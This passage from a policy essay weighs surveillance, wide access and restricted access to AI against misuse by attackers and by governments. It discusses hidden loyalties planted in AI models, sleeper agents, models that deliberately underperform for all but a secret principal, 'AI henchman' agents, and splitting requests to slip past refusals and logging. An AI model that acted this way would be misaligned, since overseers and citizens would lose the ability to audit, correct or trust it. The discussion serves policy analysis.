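False accusations are a more serious problem than the wages. Bostrom expects strong public support for jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after the destruction of a few great cities. If one person in a million is a plotter, even that policy would allow the system to wrongly select only one person in 10,000. Worldwide, it would imprison about 800,000 innocent people.

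The system would also have to cover every country if a single attack could kill billions. A state that refused to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to compel such a state. Global governance is also needed because domestic surveillance does not stop a government from starting a war, and he thinks such surveillance could make wars between states more likely.

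He argues that the possibility of a black ball is a reason for more surveillance and global governance, which people must weigh against the reasons on the other side. He does not recommend building the Panopticon, and his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance". He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, push people into conformity and let an intolerant majority impose its views, but he says little about these dangers because they are already well known.

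### Watching for coups

Supporters of preventive surveillance can add that it might also prevent some top-down misuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could help a small group seize a country. Unlike human soldiers, an automated army might obey whoever controlled its software, whether that was an enemy state that hacked it, employees of the company that built it, or politicians already in office. Surveillance could help expose people planning such a coup, as well as bioterrorists.

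Whether AI surveillance would prevent an illegal seizure of power depends on who runs it. A government could use it to catch officers or company employees who were plotting against an elected leader. But if the leader were plotting to stay in power illegally, the people running the surveillance might work for that leader. A dictator could use the same system to find people who were organising to restore elections. Cameras in ordinary homes would also reveal less about such plots than records of who had changed the army's software or given it orders, provided that courts and legislators could inspect those records. The risk of an illegal seizure of power is therefore a better reason to monitor people in power than to monitor everyone.

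*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives only limited support to the case for restricting access and preventing attacks early. The paper mentions the benefit of early prevention after warning that surveillance could help authoritarian governments identify dissenters. It also recommends keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, both within and between countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power.

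### Replies to Bostrom

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, accepts that the world may be vulnerable but argues that governments could do more before they turn to mass surveillance. He first objects to comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn, because this makes invention look random, as if society could only react to a black ball, a catastrophic technology, after drawing it. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so Ćirković proposes mapping which inventions lead to which others. Researchers could then find the dangerous ones in advance and avoid developing them. He compares this to a mechanic's knowledge of cars. The owner of a broken car may see only thousands of mysterious parts, but the mechanic knows roughly how they fit together and which tend to fail.

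Bostrom could accept much of this, since he too wants to delay dangerous technologies and admits that his urn metaphor needs modifying to allow for it. He would have more difficulty with the map, because one detailed enough to show governments where the black balls were might also show attackers. He notes that assessing risks can increase them by producing dangerous information. If officials kept the map secret, the public would have to trust their reasons for banning whole lines of research.

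Ćirković's second objection is that political conditions affect who joins the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that the cruelty of totalitarian regimes and the nihilism of their ideologies have radicalised a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. Reducing the threat of totalitarianism should therefore be a priority for security as well as for freedom. He warns of a vicious circle in which surveillance becomes oppressive, oppression creates more would-be attackers, and the larger threat seems to justify more surveillance.

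A novel can illustrate this mechanism without showing how common it is. Some attackers emerge in democracies, as Aum Shinrikyo did in Japan. But the vicious circle could begin even if totalitarianism explained only some attackers, as long as surveillance increased the total number.

One answer is that doubling the residual should add little risk, since Bostrom estimates that halving it would lower the risk by only 5–10%. Surveillance that stopped nearly every attack would more than make up for a similarly small increase, but it would have to stop nearly every one. If there were 8,000 would-be attackers and the system caught 99% of them, 80 would get through, or 160 if the surveillance had doubled their number. With the worst technologies, one would be enough. A system that was merely good would have all the political dangers of the Panopticon without reliably preventing a catastrophe.

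Bostrom's framework also gives some support to Ćirković's priority. In a note, he considers rulers who would kill a large part of their own population to stay in power. Today this would usually cause revolts and ruin the economy, but an AI police force and robot workers could prevent both. He adds that such rulers might have less reason to kill, since the AI police would already keep them safe. Even so, a ruler with the tools of preventive policing could cause the kind of catastrophe those tools are meant to prevent.

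He also suggests that a government could develop the technology in advance but leave it mostly unused until a threat appeared. Waiting to develop it would be risky, because the system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He concedes that a standby system makes oppression more likely, and the record of emergency monitoring is relevant to how much more likely. To reduce the danger, he suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must agree before the system can operate and each official sees only the information needed for a legitimate purpose. He also limits his argument to acts that almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city. However, the cameras would be able to record other activity too, so that limit would hold only while the bodies overseeing the system stayed independent.

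Bostrom adds that a careful project begun in calm times might even reduce the risk of totalitarianism, if it kept a frightened government from rushing through a worse one in a crisis. Ćirković grants that something like the Panopticon could prove necessary if humanity is unlucky enough. Both therefore accept that the case for it depends on how likely a black ball is, but neither estimates that probability.

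## The case for wide access

Bostrom and Ćirković both treat surveillance as a harm that a large enough danger could justify. Supporters of wide access worry more about restricting access to AI. If only a few companies and governments have powerful AI, nobody else may be able to resist them, and determined attackers may get hold of it anyway.

### Howard on who holds the full model

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) sets out this view in reply to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licensing their developers. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI.

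He compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that any of them will never be used for harm. Anyone who has the full model can retrain it for a new purpose, whatever tests it passed before. A government that insists on a guarantee must therefore deny most people the full model and leave them with a narrow service that the developer controls, such as ChatGPT.

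If only a few actors hold the full model, they gain an advantage that grows over time. They can retrain it, study its internal workings, and use it to improve the data and training methods for its successor. A company whose model handles most of what people read and write could also censor them or influence their beliefs.

Howard expects people who want power to go after this advantage. Some would steal the model, which is a long list of numbers and easy to copy. Some would train their own, for perhaps $100 million at 2023 prices, which most governments and large companies could afford. Others would seek senior posts in the companies that hold the models or the government departments that decide who may have them. A licensing board would be a particular target because it would have the final say over who could build the most powerful technology in the world. Established companies would try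 to bend its decisions to their own interests, and any new competitor would need its permission.

Howard also thinks that restrictions on AI would create a new reason for surveillance. People can train a model together by connecting their own computers over the internet, and the chips in gaming computers can do the work, so a government that seriously wanted to control training would have to watch personal computers too. Howard cites Yo Shavit, a policy researcher who studied how to build monitoring into AI chips and called such surveillance of individuals "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". Howard's examples show that people can train models this way, but not that volunteers could keep up with a company's data centres.

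His alternative is to regulate how people use AI. The law would punish people who use it to cause harm and require anyone who connects it to sensitive infrastructure to disclose this. If criminals could use a desktop DNA printer to make a pathogen, governments should secure the printers, which is a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers. Open models would let experts outside the big companies work on defences.

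In his first step, Howard expects too much of safety rules, few of which guarantee anything. Refusals and customer checks that stop most would-be attackers reduce the danger even if some get through. He also claims both that restrictions would leave a few people with enormous power and that models are too easy to copy for restrictions to work. These claims conflict unless copies reach criminals, rich companies and governments but not the law-abiding public. He predicts roughly this, but the gap in power shrinks as copies spread more widely.

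He advised governments not to hurry, citing a forecast of a less than 1% chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043. Faster progress would make waiting more dangerous, but it would also bring about sooner the concentration of power that worries him. His main argument assumes that AI becomes extremely powerful. If it doesn't, he thinks the proposed rules would do only limited harm.

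A minor episode in 2026 illustrates his concern about services that their owners control. Anthropic's public model Fable 5 passed risky requests to a weaker model and usually told the user. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that the first release did not tell users when it switched models over suspected distillation, which means training one model to imitate another from its answers. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and changed the safeguard. Public criticism worked, but only because people had learned about a substitution that the affected users could not see.

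### The missing limits on government

Another objection is that supporters of restriction leave out misuse by governments. Hendrycks and colleagues promised a balance between access to AI and governments' powers of surveillance. But a critic of their 2023 paper pointed out that all four of its proposals deal with misuse by individuals or companies, and none limits government surveillance.

The critic added that some of the proposals would strengthen governments. If developers had to prove a model safe before releasing its weights, open models might disappear, just as knives would if manufacturers had to prove that nobody could misuse them. A few companies would then supply all the AI, and a government could monitor and pressure them much more easily than thousands of independent users.

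The comparison with knives exaggerates what the published paper requires. A model needs only evidence that it poses a minimal risk of *catastrophic* harm, and many models could pass that test. But the paper does not address the complaint about surveillance. It describes a future in which nobody can use monitoring to suppress dissent, but proposes no law, court or technical control to bring this about. Its proposal to detect disinformation campaigns could even make the problem worse if detection meant officials reading more of what people write.

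A reader commenting on *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* makes a similar complaint about plans to prohibit dangerous AI systems. The reader argues that the systems needed to enforce a ban would increase the risk from governments, but accepts that they might still be necessary to reduce some other risk. On that view, supporters of restriction must count the added danger from government as a drawback of their plan.

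They could also respond by adding the missing limits. Customer checks and secure storage of model weights don't prevent a legislature from also banning mass surveillance. Wide access would not create those limits either.

### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should concentrate on making society harder to damage. They contrast resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm, with nonproliferation, which tries to limit how many people can obtain powerful AI.

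Part of the case for wide access is that a model often lacks the information needed to determine whether a request is harmful. Suppose a criminal wants to trick a company's employees into revealing their passwords. His software searches social media for personal details, chooses targets and uses a model to write each of them a persuasive email. Nothing in the request shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the criminal's plan exists only in his software. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training still work, no matter who or what wrote the message.

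This reasoning is weaker for requests with few innocent purposes, such as help in making a virus more lethal. Checking who customers are and why they are asking can also supply some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor dislike safeguards that depend on giving a model more information about its users, partly because attackers might steal that information.

Their second argument is that a failure of nonproliferation would be severe. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and training gets cheaper as methods and hardware improve, so governments would need increasingly harsh measures to keep the same level of control. If they relied on those measures and somebody leaked a model, society would have few other defences. Dependence on a few models could also let one flaw affect a huge number of products, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through machines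 that all ran Microsoft Windows.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their advice has risks. Some kinds of resilience, such as a free press, early warning systems and whistleblower protections, would help however AI develops, but wide release of open models could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They recommend pursuing wide release cautiously and being ready to change course, and they admit that restricting access might be necessary against a superintelligence. They choose openness because they think the more likely dangers, including mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule, come from people and organisations that use AI for their own ends.

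Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in 2026, after Anthropic gave a limited group of organisations access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in important software. The journalist Derek Thompson had argued that AI's dangers justified extraordinary government action. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they reply that such action tends to have three features: it responds to predicted harm, it restricts people who did not cause the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. They argue that a measure needs a better justification the more of these features it has.

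Narayanan and Kapoor accept that limiting access to advanced models might help for a short time. But they say open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so governments should use those months to protect schools, hospitals and power grids. To make the delay permanent, governments would have to restrict open models and even paid access to closed ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore ask supporters of restriction to specify where they would stop, such as whether they would require official approval for every new model or stop AI researchers from moving abroad.

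The historical examples are mixed. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals could use it, but it later gave up most of those controls, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. After terrorists began to use dynamite, however, the FBI expanded its surveillance, and the public accepted the change. These examples make it plausible that emergency powers can last, but they don't show how often this happens.

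The best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. Programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders have used these programs well, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that at one point 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

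In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, Schneier (2026) writes that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser, but he expects attackers to use similar models for theft, ransom and sabotage. Mozilla's success supports giving powerful AI to defenders, but it does not show that everyone should have it, because the public did not have access to Mythos.

Equal access might not give people equal security, either. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discusses tests of Mythos by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which spending more on the model produced better results. Willison quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who concludes that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. Millions of users benefit when Mozilla fixes Firefox, so it makes sense to share the cost. But a hospital with an unusual system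 may have to pay alone, and its attacker could be a foreign intelligence service.

In biology, time is a harder problem for defenders than cost. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that a software company can release a fix within hours, but a vaccine takes far longer, even if doctors have the same AI model as the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that besides information, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would help even against attackers who don't use AI.

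Like Bostrom's proposals, these controls restrict access to laboratory supplies instead of models. They affect far fewer people than checks on everyone who uses AI, so they intrude less on privacy. But they would have to work very reliably against a pathogen that could spread from a single release, and they would become less useful if equipment got cheaper or AI could teach the practical skills. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that the US government has done little to build resilience, because this requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. Supporters of restriction face the same problem, because they rely on governments to use the time that restriction gains.

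*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their view of AI but says they may be right to oppose slowing down defensive technology, precisely because AI is so unusual. But it also argues that the United States and its allies should keep control of how AI develops, which is a case for strengthening one's own side rather than for giving everyone access.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum, combines support for decentralisation with a stronger concern about dangerous technology. He first presented his approach in the essay "My techno-optimism" (reported in Fortune, 2023), and expanded it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) under the name "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He proposes speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that do not give central authorities more power.

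He therefore rejects simply making everything open. If attack is easier than defence, wide access leaves a constant risk of catastrophe and gives somebody the chance to offer protection and then stay in charge permanently. But he also objects to central control, because "the center is often itself the source of risk". His example is Covid, which may have originated in research that several governments funded, though this is disputed. He also expects governments to exempt their own militaries, and companies that work closely with them, from any AI safety rules. Relying on the strongest power requires confidence that it will "reliably be one of the good guys", he wrote in the 2023 essay, in a passage that Unchained quoted.

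Buterin illustrates the alternative with a story about an outbreak in 2042. Cheap devices test the air for the new virus, buildings filter it, and hospitals can make a vaccine from public instructions. Cryptographic methods let people share data from their devices without revealing who they are. About 60% of people wear masks when a device detects the virus and stay at home when they test positive, which is enough to shrink the outbreak without anyone tracking the population. The story describes what Buterin hopes for, and some of the technology doesn't yet exist at the price or scale it needs.

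Critics told him that such defences might take decades to build, while powerful AI might be only a few years away. He responded with two proposals. The first is legal liability, mainly for users, since they decide what to do with AI. He prefers to focus on users partly because liability for developers could push them towards closed models, identity checks and surveillance. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold some developers and service providers liable, and perhaps the owners of equipment that an AI takes over.

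If liability were not enough, he would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI machines would contain a chip that stopped them unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. One approval would cover every machine, which makes political favouritism harder because the bodies could not shut down one company or country and let its rivals continue. However, any one of the three could stop all the machines by refusing to sign, and a government could try to build chips without the control.

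Buterin has remained optimistic about computer security since the release of Mythos. Bankless reported in May 2026 that he expects AI to make formal verification much more common. This technique uses computer-checkable mathematical proofs to show that software behaves as its designers intended. A proof could rule out a whole class of attacks, so defenders would not have to find every flaw before an attacker did. But it covers only the properties the designers wrote down, and there is no comparable proof that a human body will resist a new virus.

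### Drawing antidotes from the urn

Some defenders of technological freedom apply a similar idea to Bostrom's urn, arguing that many black balls have antidotes. For example, a vaccine or better protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus. On this view, a society might be safer if it invented many things quickly and at once.

Suppose the urn contains 100 balls, including one black ball and one antidote to it. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50% chance that the black ball comes before the antidote. If they draw ten at a time, there is a 9% chance that both come in the same draw, and the chance that the black ball comes first falls to about 45%. Drawing faster also helps, because doubling the speed halves the average time between the black ball and its antidote.

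Drawing more balls at once helps only a little, and in the model everyone has an invention as soon as it is drawn. An attacker may need to use a new weapon only once, in one place, whereas an antidote may have to reach every country. Faster invention does not speed up factories and hospitals by the same amount. The argument also depends on every black ball having an antidote, which Bostrom doubts.

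A stronger argument is that the government running the surveillance might itself cause catastrophes. To prevent every catastrophe, it would have to stay in power, so it could come to treat political opponents as a threat to human survival. It would want to keep the most dangerous weapons for itself. It might also fail to use its powers for the purpose that justified them, just as governments often keep wasteful farm subsidies because a small group benefits. Bostrom stops short of recommending such a system, but anyone who does must explain why the surveillance would prevent more catastrophes than the government might cause.

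### Governments can use open models too

Wide access gives citizens and governments the same model, but Shevlane's point about unequal benefits applies here too. An interior ministry may have intercepted messages, identity photographs, large data centres and a police force, none of which a dissident with a laptop has. A model that helps her summarise a leaked document could also help the ministry search a million people's messages for her name.

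Open weights also remove the developer's power to refuse service. In the "Peer Review" case, OpenAI could ban the accounts that had used ChatGPT to fix a protest-monitoring tool, but it reported that the tool itself appeared to run on a version of Llama, an open-weight model from Meta. Meta had no account to close and could not switch off the copy. It remains unproven that any government used the tool. But a security service would not necessarily get worse results from an open model, since some of the best set-ups in Wen and Li's study of anonymous interviews used one.

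Howard could reply that governments will have powerful AI anyway, because they have the resources to train or steal it. This is persuasive for the richest states, and restricting public access would not weaken them. The argument is weaker for a poorer government with few engineers, which could save years of work by downloading a finished model.

Open weights offer citizens one protection that restricted services cannot. A person who runs a model on her own computer does not have to prove her identity, and no company keeps a log of her questions that the police could demand. This matters to a journalist or an opposition activist who wants help with sensitive documents. Running the model herself protects what she asks it, but does not stop the state from tapping her phone, tracking her movements or identifying her face on camera.

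## The case for restricting access and binding those who hold it

Supporters of this third view think some AI capabilities, such as an expert virologist's skills, are too dangerous to release to the public. But they also regard the ministers, generals and executives who would still have access as a main source of risk, and they want rules and institutions that would stop those people from using AI to seize or keep power.

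Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) why bottom-up and top-down misuse come from different people. Where attack is much easier than defence, even weak people can cause great destruction, so he worries about how many might try. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so for that he worries about the strongest actors and those closest to the AI.

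### Ruling without cooperation

Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could end this dependence, in established democracies as well as dictatorships. The paper describes three risk factors.

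The first is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. A head of state might insist, as commander of the armed forces, that military robots follow his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Human soldiers make such orders harder to carry out. Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. A leader would not have to automate the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and a few battalions were sometimes enough if they could keep other forces from intervening.

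Civil servants restrain a leader less visibly. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could have the tax office examine every donor to an opposition party, and no human inspector could object or leak the instruction. Strikes would also lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

The second risk factor is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. For example, the head of an AI company might replace his engineers with AI that obeys him, then order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until an army bought weapons that depended on these models. He would need no help from soldiers or from engineers, who might expose him. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until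 they can act on them. But Forethought wrote in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that hiding it in a major product would take too much technical work to keep secret.

The third is exclusive access to AI that is much better than people at tasks such as hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign. A small group with such a system could do without the lawyers, strategists and engineers a plot would otherwise need. Restricting access can contribute to this danger. Forethought expects companies to withhold their most dangerous capabilities from the public for good reasons, and executives and heads of state to then demand unrestricted use for themselves. Like Howard, it expects the leading developer's advantage to grow, especially once AI can do AI research.

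The risk factors reinforce one another. An executive with exclusive access to the best research system could use it to plant hidden loyalties that outside auditors, with weaker systems, might not find. A model with a hidden loyalty could also perform badly for everyone except the person it secretly serves, giving that person exclusive access to its full capabilities without anyone else knowing.

The argument rests on how past coups worked and on a forecast about technology, since nobody has yet staged a coup of this kind. All three risk factors assume AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the first two also assume that governments or armies rely on it heavily. Armies have good reasons to adopt it cautiously, though the threat of war could rush them. Office work is easier to automate than soldiering, so governments may be able to do without reluctant officials well before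 they can do without reluctant soldiers. ICE's hiring campaign alongside its use of ELITE fits this order.

### Surveillance by autocracies and democracies

Amodei also sees human reluctance as a limit on repression that AI could remove. He predicts that a government with sufficiently powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so. Such a list would be partly guesswork, but a ruler who wanted to frighten people might not care about the errors.

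Amodei worries most about China's government, because it combines advanced AI, autocracy and a surveillance state. He puts democracies with advanced AI second. Their safeguards against turning the army or intelligence services on the population could fail, because AI tools need so few people to operate them. He puts undemocratic countries with large data centres, which their governments could seize, third, and AI companies, including his own, fourth.

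He would deny China advanced chips while supplying AI to the armed forces and intelligence agencies of democracies. He thinks democracies should use AI for defence except in ways that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He treats autonomous weapons as a harder case because they have legitimate uses, but fears that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

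Existing law may not draw these lines. Amodei thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. AI could then transcribe the recordings and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new legislation, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent such abuses.

Amodei's company gains from some of his recommendations. The Decoder reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnerships with Palantir, the company that built ELITE. These interests are a reason not to let companies like his decide where to draw the line, but they don't make his warning about democracies wrong, and that warning applies to some of his own customers.

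### One request, several remedies

Forethought proposes rules for AI, technical checks on whether models follow them, and a wider division of power over the technology. To see what these could do, suppose an interior minister in a democracy faces large protests and asks the ministry's AI system to list the organisers and their home addresses, using intercepted messages, phone locations and camera footage. Without AI, he would need a team of analysts, any of whom could refuse or call a newspaper.

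The AI could also refuse. Developers write model specifications, which describe how a model should behave, and train the model to follow them. Forethought wants these specifications, and developers' contracts with governments, to forbid illegal acts. It also wants governments to bar the use of their AI to benefit a political party. But an official could divide the task into requests that look harmless. He could ask for a summary of applications to hold marches, then for the accounts that advertised each march, and then for the addresses that match a set of names. Some misuse is visible only across many sessions, so Forethought also recommends logging requests and reviewing them later, though the minister might have his list by then.

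A parliamentary committee with members from every major party could read the logs and ask why the ministry was looking up protesters. But the ministry would supply those logs and could black out most of them to protect police methods. The ruling party might also use its majority to block an inquiry. A court could act earlier if the law required a judge's approval before the system opened anyone's messages. That safeguard would fail if the ministry described the protest organisers as suspected rioters and the judge had no way to check, or if an emergency decree suspended the requirement.

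An audit for hidden loyalties would not stop this request, because the minister is making it openly. It would be useful if somebody had trained the system to send a copy of the list to party headquarters or to leave the minister's friends off it. To find out, auditors would need access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. They could still miss a loyalty planted by a developer with much better AI than theirs.

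Buying AI from several suppliers can also protect a government against a treacherous one. One company's system could check another's work and report that names were missing. The systems would have to be independent, since two products built with the same company's AI might both inherit its hidden loyalty. But having several suppliers can weaken each one's ability to refuse the government, because the minister could take his request to whichever supplier's system was most likely to comply. To prevent this, the contracts would all need the same minimum rules. Even then, the ministry could download an open-weight model and train it not to refuse.

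If opposition parties and journalists had equally capable AI, they could search arrest records for signs that the police were targeting organisers, and prepare legal challenges. But they would not have the ministry's intercepted messages, so sharing the capability would help them respond to the list more than prevent it. Forethought would vary access by capability, making AI that is good at political strategy widely available, giving hacking tools first to people who secure critical systems, and keeping military research restricted but supervised by several government bodies.

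Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It still expects them to help, partly because some leaders would abuse power only if they had an easy opportunity. A minister who had to renegotiate a contract, find another supplier and deceive a judge might give up on the list. For now, he would also need police officers to visit the addresses.

### Several laboratories

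A government can have several independent suppliers only if several organisations can build advanced AI. Forethought therefore opposes merging a country's AI development into one project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A single project would have no comparable developer to audit it, and a flaw or hidden loyalty in its models could affect the whole government. However, a merger could improve security against theft and reduce the pressure to race.

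The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed dividing the work among several democratically governed laboratories. The laboratories could check one another's models, and democratic control would give the public a say that it lacks over a private company.

Much depends on where the laboratories are and who can overrule them. Amodei warns that even if several countries had equally powerful AI and none could conquer the others, each government could still use its AI to repress its own people. A laboratory in Canada would do little to help protesters in a country whose government ran its own laboratory. Protecting them would require either a body with access to the AI that could obstruct that government from within, or an agreement among the laboratories that let outsiders inspect how each one used its models.

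### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Fear of prison or a lawsuit gives officials a reason to disobey illegal orders, but an AI system has no such fear. In *Law-Following AI*, O’Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) use the term "AI henchman" for an AI agent that is loyal to its user and obeys the law only when breaking it would get the user into trouble. They propose that the law should require the use of agents that refuse to break the law even when ordered to, in high-stakes settings such as government.

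In one hypothetical case, a prison warden wants to punish a disrespectful prisoner, so he forges a doctor's note to stop the man's medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses some of his sight. In the United States the prisoner could sue the warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant statute applies only to a "person", the state in the example is immune, and the medical staff were deceived. An AI that refused to forge the note would have prevented the injury.

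O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to limit AI by law rather than by a developer's moral values, because laws have more democratic legitimacy and courts can settle what they mean. The later *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few of the scholars at the workshop disputed that the threat of liability would deter government AI less than it deters human officials.

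Models can now answer many legal questions well. According to the workshop report, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But an exam does not test whether a model will refuse a superior who insists that an order is legal. Developers also still cannot guarantee that models will follow any particular set of rules.

The minister's request would be harder to judge than most exam questions. If the AI relied on its own reading of the law, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and act on it in thousands of cases. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many rules binding a government are unlikely ever to come before a court. Secret surveillance is especially likely to escape review, because people who don't know they are on a list cannot challenge it.

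### Costs of dividing control

Each additional organization with access to a dangerous capability adds some risk that an employee will steal or misuse it. Suppose that chance is 1 in 100,000 per year for each employee with access. One organization with 200 such employees would create a yearly risk of about 0.2%, and ten such organizations a risk of about 2%. If theft or misuse by employees were as harmful as abuse by those in charge, sharing access among ten organizations instead of one would be worthwhile only if it cut the yearly risk of abuse by those in charge by more than 1.8 percentage points. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. Letting auditors use a model on the developer's servers, without giving them a copy, would reduce the risk added by sharing.

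Abuse is also less likely when several independent bodies must all agree than when any one of them can act alone. If three bodies each have an independent 10% chance of going along with an abusive plan, the chance of abuse is 27% when any one of them can carry it out and 0.1% when all three must approve. Forethought suggests joint approval for orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. Joint approval makes it easier for one body to block a legitimate order in an emergency. It also offers little protection if one party controls all three bodies, because their decisions would no longer be independent and the chance of abuse could be close to 10% under either arrangement.

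### Who writes the rules

A ruler with a loyal legislature could make the minister's list legal. AI that follows the law would then compile it, perhaps more thoroughly than human officials who thought the new law was wrong. Even without a new law, AI would have no legal reason to refuse to analyse recordings of public conversations if Amodei is right that the US constitution permits such recordings. Requiring a change in the law still has some value, because a legislature usually has to debate and publish a law, which warns opponents, whereas a minister can give an order in secret.

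A leader may not even need the legislature. The US president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require government AI to reject a presidential interpretation that seemed wrong. If the AI had to accept it, the president could tell the AI how to read the laws meant to restrain the president.

Alternatively, developers could set limits that a government cannot change, as Anthropic did when it refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance. This could protect people from a government that had rewritten the law. But developers are not elected, and a company that could stop a government from using its AI to list protest organisers could also stop it from using that AI to lawfully investigate the company. Forethought considers the leaders of AI companies the most likely source of hidden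 loyalties, so giving them more control over what government AI will do could increase that risk while reducing the risk of government abuse.

Developers would have less discretion if they published their rules and let courts settle disputes about them. That would give judges more power, since one judge's ruling could change how every law-following AI in the country behaved. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such cases to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

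## How state misuse differs from misuse by individuals, and how long it lasts

Any decision about access to AI trades the danger from private attackers against the danger from those in power. These dangers differ in more than how many people they might harm. The table describes a typical case of each.

| | Bottom-up misuse | Top-down misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Possibly thousands, most of them unknown to the police | A few governments and companies, all well known |
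| Resources | Usually small: a laptop, savings, perhaps a laboratory job | Police, armies, tax revenue and records on the whole population |
| Speed of harm | Hours for a cyberattack, weeks or months for an epidemic | Usually years, as surveillance spreads and opposition shrinks |
| Visibility | Hidden during preparation, usually obvious afterwards | Often secret, or public under the name of security |
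| Legality | A crime almost everywhere | Often lawful, because the government can change the law |
| Who can stop it | Police, AI developers, laboratory suppliers, other governments | Courts, legislatures, officials who refuse, voters, rebels, foreign armies |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent, but societies have recovered from every attack so far | Societies usually recover once the regime falls, if it falls |

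The most important difference is legality, because it affects who will try to stop the misuse. A government that wants to read its critics' letters can change the law to allow it, while a private person who wants to build a nerve-gas bomb has no way to make that legal. On 28 February 1933, the day after an arsonist burned the German parliament building, Hitler's government obtained an emergency decree that suspended the constitutional rights to free speech, assembly and private correspondence. The police could then lawfully open letters and tap telephones, and the decree stayed in force until 1945.

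A government also controls most of the bodies that would investigate it. If a private group uses AI to plan an attack, the police can search its members' homes and demand the developer's logs. But if an interior minister uses AI to track the opposition, the victims must complain to police who report to him. Independent courts and legislators can still act against him, but he and his colleagues can weaken them in advance, for instance by changing how judges are appointed.

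Top-down misuse is slower, which should give people time to object, but they may not notice when they need to. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden disaster, as institutions came to depend on AI. They add that this would happen only if people handed decisions to AI and also lost every realistic way of taking them back.

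Grey and Segerie (2025) make a similar distinction in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. They call a harm catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. AI surveillance that lets a government control hundreds of millions of people counts as catastrophic, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove counts as existential, though both governments might use the same cameras and software.

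### Deaths caused by governments and by terrorists

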